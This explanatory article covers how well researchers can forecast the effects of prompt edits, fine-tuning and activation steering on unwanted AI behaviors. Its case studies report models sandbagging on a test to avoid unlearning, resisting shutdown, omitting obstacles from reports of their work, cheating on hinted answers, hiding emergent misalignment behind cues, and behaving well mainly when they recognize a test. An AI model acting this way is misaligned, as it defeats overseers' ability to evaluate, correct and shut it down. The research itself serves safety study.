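# How well researchers can forecast which interventions remove unwanted behaviors from AI models

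## What is forecast and how forecasts are scored

A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Their behavior comes from training on an enormous body of text, and then on examples and ratings of good answers, rather than from hand-written rules. Some of that behavior is unwanted. A model may flatter its users, make up facts, or report a job as finished when it ran into an obstacle halfway. To fix this, developers can reword the model's instructions, train it further, or alter the numbers inside it while it runs. Each attempt takes time and some require a training run, so it helps to know beforehand which remedy will work.

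A deliberate change of this kind is an intervention, and its effect is the difference between how often the behavior occurs with it and without it. A forecast is a prediction of an effect, recorded before the forecaster learns the result. Whether an intervention "works" can mean whether it changes the behavior at all, whether it does better than the alternatives, or how large the change is. People often treat these as the same question, but a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about the others.

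### Unwanted behaviors and their rates

An unwanted behavior is something a model does at a measurable rate that its developers don't want it to do. Some unwanted behaviors are trivial, such as the goblins and gremlins that OpenAI's models began to put into their metaphors, which *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A more serious example is that OpenAI's November 2026 models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, according to OpenAI's documentation, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

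Models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce the unwanted behavior one time and not the next. Researchers therefore send the prompt many times and count how often the behavior appears. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model made a certain mistake in 26 of 30 responses to a coding question, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters in the code. The renaming lowered the rate of the mistake by about 83 percentage points.

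This kind of count has sampling error. If the true rate is 50%, an estimate from 30 responses will typically be off by about 9 points in either direction, which is negligible for a drop of 83 points but can obscure a drop of 3. Rare behaviors are even harder to measure. A behavior that never appears in 100 responses may still have a true rate of nearly 3%, which would mean many bad answers in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Developers therefore test for serious but uncommon misconduct on a much larger scale. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, where Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more severe kinds of misbehavior.

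Researchers also have to decide whether a given response shows the behavior. A computer can count mentions of goblins, but flattery and thoroughness require judgment, so researchers usually have a second language model grade the responses using written criteria.

### Kinds of intervention

The easiest intervention is a prompt edit, a change to the text that the model reads before it answers. It takes effect at once and leaves the model itself unchanged. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT praise almost anything its users wrote. OpenAI first tried to fix this by changing the system message, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) published a comparison of the two versions, and the faulty one included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference.

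Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A developer whose model gives harmful advice might fine-tune it on several thousand conversations in which an assistant behaves well. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) did this with up to 10,000 such examples.

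Developers can also change the training data, or the rewards that steer training, before they make the next model. OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with a goblin or gremlin above answers to the same problem without one. The habit then spread to conversations where the user hadn't chosen the personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so for that model OpenAI edited the prompt in Codex, its coding tool, instead.

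Then there are changes to a model's internals while it runs. As a model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, in one layer after another. Steering adds something to them. To find out what to add, researchers run the model on prompts that express a behavior and on prompts that suppress it, and subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other. The result is a direction, and the intervention amounts to

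new activation = old activation + strength × direction

at every position in the text. With a suitable direction a developer can make a model more concise, say, without retraining it or touching the prompt. Ablation takes something away instead, by setting part of the activations to zero or by stripping out a direction. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, worked with BERT, an older language model, and tried among other things to erase its record of whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. They could then look at whether it still preferred "locks" to "lock" in a sentence about a boy with some keys.

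### Removing a behavior, hiding it and moving it

When the measured rate falls to zero, the behavior may be gone, or it may only be dormant on the inputs the researchers tested. The goblin behavior in Codex is a mild case of dormancy. An instruction suppresses it, but the tendency is still in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that starts the tool without the instruction for users who want the behavior back.

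Fine-tuning can produce the same situation without an obvious trigger. Dubiński and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. Mixing in harmless data is a proposed cure for emergent misalignment, and by the usual test it worked, since the model gave no misaligned answers. The researchers then asked questions closer to the training data. The model always replied normally to a user who was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned replies 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The gap was wider for models trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code. They gave misaligned answers to the ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when a system message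 asked for the answer in the form of Python code.

These set-ups are small and artificial, and Dubiński and colleagues point out that the interventions also lowered the rate of unwanted behavior on prompts with such cues, so a developer may still want to use them. But a test that finds no unwanted behavior doesn't show that the model is free of it.

An intervention that fixes its target behavior can also change others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) toward about 50 behaviors, one at a time, and had a judge model grade the answers on 67 behaviors each time. Steering one behavior shifted roughly 22 to 33 others. Most shifts were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, but steering in random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007, so the side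 effects don't come simply from altering activations. The number of side effects also varied widely with the behavior steered. In the smallest model, steering toward initiative affected 36 other behaviors, while steering toward detecting harmful intent affected 9.

The effects of steering depend on the method as well as the behavior it targets. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, compared two ways of computing a steering direction to reduce one type of hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). One method also reduced a second type of hallucination, while the other made it worse.

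Canby and colleagues call the two requirements completeness and selectivity. A complete intervention fully transforms the property it targets, and a selective one leaves other properties alone. Every method they tried gave up some of one to get more of the other. They studied only one older model and two grammatical properties, so the trade-off may not hold generally, though the steering results also suggest it.

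The forecast "Mixing in harmless data will bring misaligned answers down to zero" was correct for the standard questions in the fish experiment but wrong for the fishing trip. A forecast has to specify the inputs on which researchers will measure the behavior, and which other behaviors they will check, so that nobody can reinterpret it afterwards.

### Model organisms, nudges and megastudies

Researchers often want to test remedies on a behavior whose origin they know, so they deliberately train a model to have the unwanted behavior. They call such a model a model organism, and the poisonous-recipe model is an example. A standing concern is that a behavior produced by a little narrow training may be easier to remove, or to detect by inspection, than one that arose on its own.

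The longest record of forecasts about interventions concerns people. A nudge slightly changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or their prices. A text message reminding someone that a flu vaccine is waiting at the pharmacy is a nudge, while a discount on the vaccine is not.

A megastudy is one large experiment that tests many interventions at once on the same outcome and the same population. Two well-known examples are a test of 53 ways to get gym members to exercise and a test of 22 text messages about flu vaccination. It is easier to tell which intervention works best from a megastudy than from separate experiments, which differ in their participants, timing and outcome measures.

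### What a forecast can state

A forecast can predict the direction of an effect (whether the behavior will become more or less common), its size, such as a drop of 12 percentage points, or how several interventions will rank from most to least effective. It can also assign a probability to a claim that will turn out true or false, such as "this edit will change the rate by at least 30 points".

A claim of that last kind needs a rule for borderline results. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points, counted it as false if the change was at most 15 points, and excluded results in between. This makes their questions less ambiguous, but also easier than the ones developers face, where many effects fall between those thresholds.

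Skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to another. In the steering experiments, the strength of a side effect depended mostly on which behavior was affected, since some behaviors shift easily whatever the researchers steer. Knowing which behaviors those are is enough to rank side effects by strength reasonably well. The direction of the shift depended on the particular pair of steered and affected behaviors, and it was not always intuitive. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made the answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Ong and colleagues needed a separate method to predict direction, which traces how a change would travel through the layers of the unsteered model. It was right for 68 to 78% of the major side effects it flagged.

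### The scores

For forecasts of size the usual score is the mean squared error. Take each forecast, subtract the true effect, square the difference, and average over all n interventions:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (forecast − effect)²

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. Because errors are squared, one miss by 10 points raises the score as much as a hundred misses by 1 point.

The mean squared error is also the sum of two parts, the square of the average error and the variance of the errors around that average. The average error is the forecaster's bias, a tendency to guess too high or too low across the board, and the variance measures the remaining scatter. Pooling several people's forecasts of the same effect by averaging them can cancel scatter between their guesses, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share. For example, if the true effect is 2 and two people guess 0 and 4, each has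 a squared error of 4, but their pooled forecast has an error of zero.

The Brier score applies the same idea to probabilities. The outcome counts as 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives a claim an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe, and the best expected squared error by reporting the average value they actually expect.

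Other measures depend only on the order or pattern of the forecasts. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is high when larger forecasts go with larger effects. Adding 10 to every forecast, or doubling them all, leaves it unchanged. Rank correlation uses only the order. For probabilities, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) also measures order. It is the chance that a forecaster gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect sorting yields 1. A forecaster who gives every true claim 90% and every false claim 80% gets a perfect AUROC of 1. But with equal numbers of true and false claims, that forecaster's Brier score is 0.325, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time.

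### Baselines

A forecast's score means little on its own. A mean squared error of 6 is excellent if effects range over 50 points but poor if they range over 3. Scoring a simple rule on the same questions gives a baseline for comparison.

*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) compared five sets of expert forecasts with simple models. In one set, 76 psychologists estimated the chances that 44 published psychology findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. Their Brier score was 0.31, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. A rule that treated every finding as false, with a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, also scored 0.31. A simple statistical model that used the size of the original effect scored 0.23, but it had an unfair advantage because Bowen had fitted it to the results of the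 repeat experiments. The psychologists' score is an average over individual forecasts, and a pooled forecast might have done better.

Bowen also estimated the best achievable score, 0.16, by scoring the best forecast one could construct after seeing the experimental results. A perfect score was impossible because an experiment only estimates the true effect. The usable range ran from about 0.16 to 0.25, and the psychologists' 0.31 was above it.

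The standard baseline for forecasting the effects of interventions is the null forecast, which predicts that every effect is zero. It requires no knowledge, but it is hard to beat when most interventions do little. For a study of whether a tool helps people understand a model, a more suitable baseline is the transcript-only baseline, a forecaster who sees the text of the exchange but has no tool that reads the model's internals. The tool's uplift is the gain in accuracy over that forecaster.

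### A worked example

Suppose five interventions cut an unwanted behavior by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, and a forecaster predicts cuts of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18.

| Intervention | True cut | Forecast | Squared error | Null forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 12 | 121 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 14 | 144 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 16 | 169 | 0 | 9 |
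| E | 4 | 18 | 196 | 0 | 16 |
| Mean | 2 | 14 | 146 | 0 | 6 |

The forecaster has the order exactly right, and the correlation is 1. But the mean squared error is 146, about 24 times that of the null forecast (6), which requires no knowledge.

A developer who has time for only one intervention and uses the forecaster's numbers would choose E, the best of the five, which cuts the behavior by 4 points. The null forecast has a far better score, but it is the same for all five interventions, so a developer who relies on it has to pick at random and can expect a cut of 2 points.

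Almost all of the mean squared error of 146 comes from bias. The forecasts are too high by 12 points on average, which contributes 144 (12 squared), and the variation in the errors around that average adds 2. Subtracting 12 from every forecast lowers the mean squared error to 2, which beats the null forecast. But a person who predicted a cut of 2 points for each of the five interventions would also score 2, without knowing which is best. The squared error reflects the forecaster's knowledge of the order only after a further correction, because the forecasts also exaggerate the differences between interventions. Subtracting 10 from each original forecast and halving the result brings the error to zero, but that correction requires some measured results to calibrate against.

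A forecaster who predicts cuts of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 ranks the interventions exactly backwards but has a mean squared error of 8, a small fraction of 146. If the developer followed this forecast, they would choose intervention A, which does nothing.

The size of the effect still matters. Suppose each intervention makes the model slower, and the developer would accept this only for a cut of at least 5 points. None of the five interventions meets that threshold. The null forecast would correctly lead the developer to reject them all, while the forecaster with the perfect ranking would lead the developer to adopt them all. That forecaster does better at predicting whether an intervention has any effect, since it expects all five to help and is right about four, while the null forecast is right only about A.

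The example also treats the true effects as known, but a real study has to estimate them. If the behavior occurs in about half of all responses, measuring an effect with a typical error of 1 percentage point takes about 5,000 responses with each intervention and as many without it. With only 30 of each, the typical error is about 13 points. The measured order of these five interventions would then be mostly chance, and even a forecaster who ranked them correctly would often score poorly.

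## The case for treating forecasts of interventions as a test of understanding

Developers want forecasts to help them choose a remedy. Some researchers also want them as a test of understanding, because a person who can predict what a change will do to a model probably understands something about how it works. Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind hold a version of this view. The team works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its weights and activations. The team used to aim to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why it gave up that goal and what it does instead.

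### Proxy tasks

The team is ultimately concerned with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Nobody can experiment on such systems yet because they don't exist, so the team picks an intermediate goal, such as stopping models from acting differently when they notice a test. It then picks a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that measures progress toward that goal. The team's examples of proxy tasks include finding the hidden goal of a model organism, stopping emergent misalignment without changing the training data, and predicting which prompt changes will stop an undesired behavior.

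The main reason to treat forecasts as a test of understanding is that researchers easily fool themselves. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda points out that an insight can be false, or true but useless. An objective task exposes the false insights, and choosing a task that resembles a real safety problem should filter out the useless ones.

When a project aims to understand a behavior, the task can be as simple as predicting from a hypothesis what effect an intervention will have, then testing the prediction. In one of Google DeepMind's examples, the hypothesis is that a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations. If so, ablating that direction should make the model answer harmful requests. The team wants such predictions to concern behavior. "Steering with this vector increases blackmail" is better evidence than "this feature represents awareness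 of being in a test", because the second claim is itself an interpretation.

The team warns that people can get better at a proxy task without getting closer to the real goal. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark of such cases but miss strategic deception. Researchers also disagree about when to use proxy tasks. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it no longer recognized tests as tests, finds proxy tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research.

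### The lesson of sparse autoencoders

The team's confidence in proxy tasks comes partly from a year it spent on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of items from a large dictionary of directions:

activation ≈ amount₁ × direction₁ + amount₂ × direction₂ + …

For any text, nearly all the amounts are zero, and researchers hope each remaining direction stands for a recognizable concept. The reconstruction error is the difference between the original activation and the sum. For the first part of 2024, the team judged its autoencoders by how small this error was when they used few directions at a time.

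It found designs that improved the score, but couldn't tell what the improvement meant. Zero error would have been a superb result, but it was unrealistic. Nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful, or what it would be useful for. Nanda says he doesn't think he learned much in those six months.

The team learned more when it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on interpretable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They were good at finding things researchers had not thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. But when researchers wanted to detect or change a concept they already had in mind, simpler methods worked better, including steering and linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations). The team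 then cut back its work on autoencoders.

This experience supports the broad claim that a method should be judged by something other than its own internal score. The failed prediction about classifiers comes closest to supporting the narrower claim that forecasting is the right test. The team predicted a result based on its belief about what interpretable features were good for, and the prediction was wrong.

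### The argument and its premises

Karvonen and colleagues make most of the following argument. The true causes of a model's behavior are usually unknown, so researchers usually can't check an explanation directly. But a correct explanation implies what the model would do if something changed. Researchers can make the change and observe the result, so accurate predictions are evidence for the explanation.

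Researchers know the cause of a model organism's behavior when they trained it in, and they could grade explanations against that. Google DeepMind likes such exercises but holds them to a higher standard than work on ordinary models because they are artificial. In one exercise, researchers tried to find a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model by fine-tuning. The data they received included obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search.

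Researchers can also check an explanation by asking the model, but its answer can depend on how they ask. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues had the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 improve a funding email for a company. The company's files revealed that its main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority, and in 65% of runs the model raised concerns in the email to investors. When it had to justify its edits, it cited investor protection in 97% of these runs, legal compliance in 96% and ethics in 84%. When the researchers asked it to rank its motives instead, it put human rights first. They needed an experiment to tell which account was better. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate of raising concerns to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change, which supported the second account.

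Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues for looking inside the model, since outward behavior may not reveal whether a model is scheming. Gao wants researchers to find the circuit behind a behavior, the small set of components that produces it, and then disable everything else. If the behavior survives, the circuit is enough to explain it. This check is more direct than editing a prompt, but it still tests a prediction about an intervention, in this case on the model's internals. So Gao's disagreement with Nanda's team is mostly about which interventions to predict. Gao concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest checks of this kind.

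For some writers, a correct explanation almost by definition implies what would happen under a change. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field as the search for explanations that are, among other things, causal and falsifiable. In practice, an explanation predicts the result of an edit only if the edit changes what the researchers meant it to change. Singh and colleagues studied DeepSeek R1 on a math test whose documentation said that a score above 50% would lead to "unlearning" instead of deployment. R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs. The researchers suspected that it thought the user wanted a low score, so they added a sentence saying that the goal was to measure its maximum ability. R1 still underperformed 34.9% of the time, but its written reasoning showed that it had noticed the sentence and argued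 its way around it, so this result may not count against their explanation. More thorough rewrites brought the rate down to 4.2%.

A stronger cause can also mask a real one. Moving the surveillance company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered Kimi's rate only from 65% to 59%. With the ethical and legal triggers already removed, the same move lowered it from 19% to 3%.

The researchers address these problems by reading the model's reasoning to see whether an edit took effect, and by trying several different edits aimed at the same cause. This is sensible, but anyone whose forecast fails can still blame the edit. To prevent this, a forecaster has to say beforehand how they will judge whether the edit worked.

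Chance is easier to deal with. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that a single changed answer is weak evidence about an explanation, since answers vary between runs. Forecasting how often a behavior occurs across many runs avoids this problem.

The last step, from accurate predictions to a correct explanation, is the weakest, because a wrong explanation can also predict correctly. How much a result favors explanation A over explanation B depends on how strongly each one predicted it:

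odds of A over B afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the result if A is true ÷ probability if B is true)

A result triples the odds of explanation A over explanation B if A made it 90% likely and B only 30%, but leaves them unchanged if both made it 90% likely, however impressive the forecast looked. Singh and colleagues therefore look for edits for which the rival explanations predict different results. If Kimi objected to surveillance on purely ethical grounds, it should have raised concerns at similar rates whoever received the email. In fact, it did so in 88% of runs when writing to the board, 29% when writing to a reporter and 11% when writing to landlords, so its objections depended both on ethics and on whether the recipient had money at stake.

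A practical objection is that researchers who can run an edit don't need to forecast its result. Karvonen and colleagues accept that this makes their test, in which tools that read activations gave no uplift, a proxy. Developers mostly use such tools when they can't check the answer. The hope is that a method that predicts checkable results well can also be trusted on results that can't be checked, but the argument so far doesn't establish that.

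### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers were judging explanations by prediction well before Nanda's team changed course. By the standard called simulatability, an explanation is good if it helps a person predict what a model will output. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) traces this idea to work by Doshi-Velez and Kim in 2017, among others. Counterfactual simulatability asks for predictions on altered inputs, which is harder because the explanation can't help just by revealing the model's original output.

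Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this to explanations that language models write in ordinary prose. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would infer that it will also say penguins can fly. The precision of the explanation is the share of such inferences that match the model's actual answers, counting only the questions on which the explanation implies an answer. The researchers also measured generality, which is higher when those questions are more varied:

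generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions

Precision on yes-or-no questions was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most people in Morocco avoid pork, but it also answered that it isn't hard to find pork belly there. Precision was unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to give explanations that people like wouldn't necessarily make those explanations more predictive.

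A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would have done with no explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues supply that baseline in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They had five language models predict the answers of 18 others on about 7,000 pairs of related questions, with and without the answering model's explanation, and calculated

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

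If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for instance, it closes 30% of the gap to perfect prediction. The explanations closed between 11.0% and 36.5% of that gap. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, so the benefit didn't come just from reading a plausible argument. Some explanations still misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 justified a moral choice by saying that it wouldn't actively cause harm, then made the opposite choice when the researchers swapped the genders of the people involved.

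These tests change the question given to the model but not the model itself. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) instead proposed judging interpretability methods by intervening on the model's internals. If a method labels a feature of the activations "coffee", the label can be treated as a forecast that strengthening that feature will make the model write about coffee. The paper tested this with ten simple topics and 210 open-ended prompts on four small models, and measured both how often the topic appeared and whether the text still made sense.

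Sparse autoencoders did badly, partly because their labels were wrong. For example, a feature labeled as references to coffee sometimes responded to beans. The two best methods, which translate activations directly into the words they make more likely, succeeded about 50 to 60% of the time while keeping the text roughly as coherent as before. Asking the model to write about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of these methods. This matters to anyone who wants to control a model, but it also shows that control is an imperfect test of understanding, since asking a model to write about coffee takes no knowledge of how it works. Orgad, Barez and colleagues later proposed more broadly, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, that the field be judged by the decisions and interventions its findings make possible.

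### Why models resisted shutdown

Nanda's team tried its approach on a much-discussed case of apparent misbehavior. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behavior in AI systems, had reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task. One explanation was that the models had something like a survival drive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* proposes instead that the models had conflicting instructions and didn't know which took priority.

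In the team's version of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through math problems on a simulated computer, running a command to get each new one. The third problem came with a notice that the next use of the command would trigger a shutdown. Obeying meant running the command anyway, which would leave the task unfinished. The team counted anything else as noncompliance, including harmless steps such as the model's attempts to save its answers.

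When the instructions said in advance that the model must allow a shutdown, it still did not comply immediately in 16% of runs. The team read its reasoning in those runs and found attempts to work out how to finish the task or save its progress. In 89% of them, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. So the team rewrote the instructions to say that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else. This change should remove the resistance if the model was confused, but some should remain if it had a strong survival drive, particularly if the team also told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model.

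| Situation | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| Same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the task is finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The rewritten instructions also eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each, which makes it somewhat less likely that the team had merely found a wording that suited Gemini.

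The result is strong evidence against a strong survival drive, but weaker evidence against a weak one that clear instructions can override, as the team acknowledges. The rewrite also changed two things at once, since it said which instruction took priority and told the model to keep running the command. Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands altogether, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown, so part of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from the instruction to keep running the command. The team did not publish a numerical forecast, and one investigator later said in the comments that the rewrite had worked surprisingly well, so the explanation let them predict the direction of the effect but apparently not its size.

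The fix was also less general than the table suggests. Some resistance remained when Palisade tested its own clarified prompts, and those prompts worked less well in Google DeepMind's set-up than Google DeepMind's wording did. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade's later paper covering thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, reports that models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system message than when it came from the user. Palisade found this surprising, and the idea of conflicting instructions does not predict it. Some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with Google DeepMind's wording. The Google DeepMind team suggested afterwards that models trained for coding may be drawn to anything resembling a coding puzzle.

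A critic in the comments on the original write-up offered a third explanation: the model did work out that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, but it gave more weight to an explicit order. This explanation fits every row of the table as well as confusion does. The critic asked whether a general instruction to follow the user's intent would also stop the resistance, and guessed that it wouldn't. The person who replied agreed, on the grounds that the model didn't know what the user intended, so the two made the same forecast while disagreeing about the cause.

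## The case that forecasting skill and understanding come apart

The two commenters made the same forecast about shutdown but disagreed about why Gemini resisted it. More generally, a forecast can be right without showing what caused the behavior. Some critics say developers can often do without forecasts, or can change a model they barely understand. Others point out that a forecaster can do well without knowing any mechanism, and that even an accurate forecast can lead to a bad decision.

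### When the experiment is cheaper than the forecast

A developer can test whether a reworded prompt stops a model from flattering its users by trying it on a thousand conversations and counting the flattering replies. The count will be more accurate than almost any forecast, and it may use fewer resources. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) predicts the effects of edits inside mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through a few of their many sub-networks. Its method currently takes more computation than making the edits and rerunning the model.

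An argument by the interpretability researcher Sam Marks extends this point from prompts to training. He argues that ordinary machine learning needs inputs on which a behavior shows up and some way to judge the outputs, such as labels, demonstrations or a grader. Given both, training can usually produce a model that behaves well on those inputs, so developers can generally fix problems they can observe. Marks is addressing colleagues who want to use interpretability against flattery or jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), and he expects ordinary training to work better on those problems. If training against an observed behavior nearly always works, developers don't need to explain the behavior or predict the remedy's effect.

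A recent experiment partly supports him. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight models to cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt hinted at a wrong answer, for instance by claiming that a senior researcher had endorsed it. They then tried several ways of training the cheating out. The table shows how often a hint made a model switch to the hinted answer on questions it got right without the hint.

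| Stage or remedy | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 19.8% |
| After training to cheat | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 74.8% |
| Unlearning | 44.7% | 0.6% |
| The paper's new method | 2.0% | 1.6% |

Fine-tuning on correct answers worked on both models, as Marks would expect, and they cheated less than they had originally. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers and penalized the planted ones, worked on one model and failed on the other. Unlearning, which trains a model away from its bad answers, had the opposite results. The 0.6% for unlearning on Qwen3-4B is also misleading, because the model then answered fewer than 1% of the hinted questions correctly. A developer could therefore easily choose the wrong kind of training, even for a behavior that is easy to observe.

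He and colleagues also trained the repaired models further, either on the original bad examples or on unrelated reasoning problems. Ordinary fine-tuning often suppressed the cheating only shallowly, and it came back easily. The new method, which makes a model practice recovering from the middle of a bad answer, usually had a longer-lasting effect. With Qwen3-4B, however, ordinary fine-tuning held up better under heavy retraining on the bad examples. Measuring the cheating right after the repair doesn't show whether it will return with further training, so a forecast would be useful to a developer whose customers will keep training the model.

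Marks names two situations in which his rule fails. In the first, developers can't judge the behavior, as when a model cheats on a coding task too subtly for reviewers to notice. In the second, they can't collect the right data. If all the X-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, a classifier may learn to recognize the hospital instead of the disease. A more worrying example is a model that behaves well until it is certain it has a real opportunity to do harm, since any opportunity the developers stage might contain signs that it is fake.

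These exceptions are awkward for forecasters too. Nobody can score a forecast about an opportunity that nobody can safely create.

The best answer so far is to build cases in which researchers have the missing data but withhold it. Marks and his colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it learned to recognize gender. They identified the concepts it relied on and removed those related to gender, without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors. When they then tested the classifier on such biographies, it identified professions accurately. Understanding the classifier let them correct it without the data they would otherwise have needed. It remains unclear whether the same approach would work on a model that deliberately hides its behavior.

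### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Better data may also not stop models from recognizing tests, since a model could still recognize a more realistic test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's report on its assessment of the model, describes an attempt to address this problem by steering. That attempt is also the best-known case of an intervention that worked although the researchers understood little about why.

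One of Anthropic's tests used 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, a model working for a company has been leaking proprietary techniques, and a maintenance window lets it delete the evidence without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the scenarios, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 also remarked in more than 80% of the scenarios that the situation looked like a test.

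Anthropic's researchers picked 14 directions in the model's activations that they suspected were involved in this recognition. Ten came from sparse autoencoders, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as a sentence announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. They steered the model away from each direction in turn, and each time it mentioned tests less. Steering away from some of the directions also led it to misbehave, mostly in 1 to 5% of scenarios and at most in 8 to 9%. Steering along ten randomly chosen autoencoder features produced no misaligned actions, so the effect didn't come simply from disturbing the model.

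Nanda's team at Google DeepMind concluded that partial understanding is enough. Anthropic's researchers repaired a test that had stopped working, even though they had a very incomplete picture of what was happening inside the model. The method that worked best, a direction derived from a single pair of prompts, was also one of the simplest. It outperformed features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years developing.

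The researchers' partial understanding was enough to suggest that steering would make the model talk less about tests, as every direction they tried did, but not to predict which directions would change the model's conduct or by how much. They also had to find suitable steering strengths by trial and error. The effect didn't carry over reliably to other scenarios. Steering produced one or a few misaligned actions on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and none on a set about financial crimes.

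The case is also weaker evidence than Google DeepMind's summary implies. Google DeepMind treats a rate of roughly 8% as the misalignment that the steering revealed, but this was the highest rate from 14 attempts. Anthropic couldn't rule out that some steering directions mixed test recognition with ethical behavior, although it thought this unlikely. In one transcript, the steered model deleted the files without any of the usual deliberation, which might mean the steering had damaged its reasoning. Anthropic concluded that good behavior depended partly on recognizing tests, but said it didn't yet understand the mechanism.

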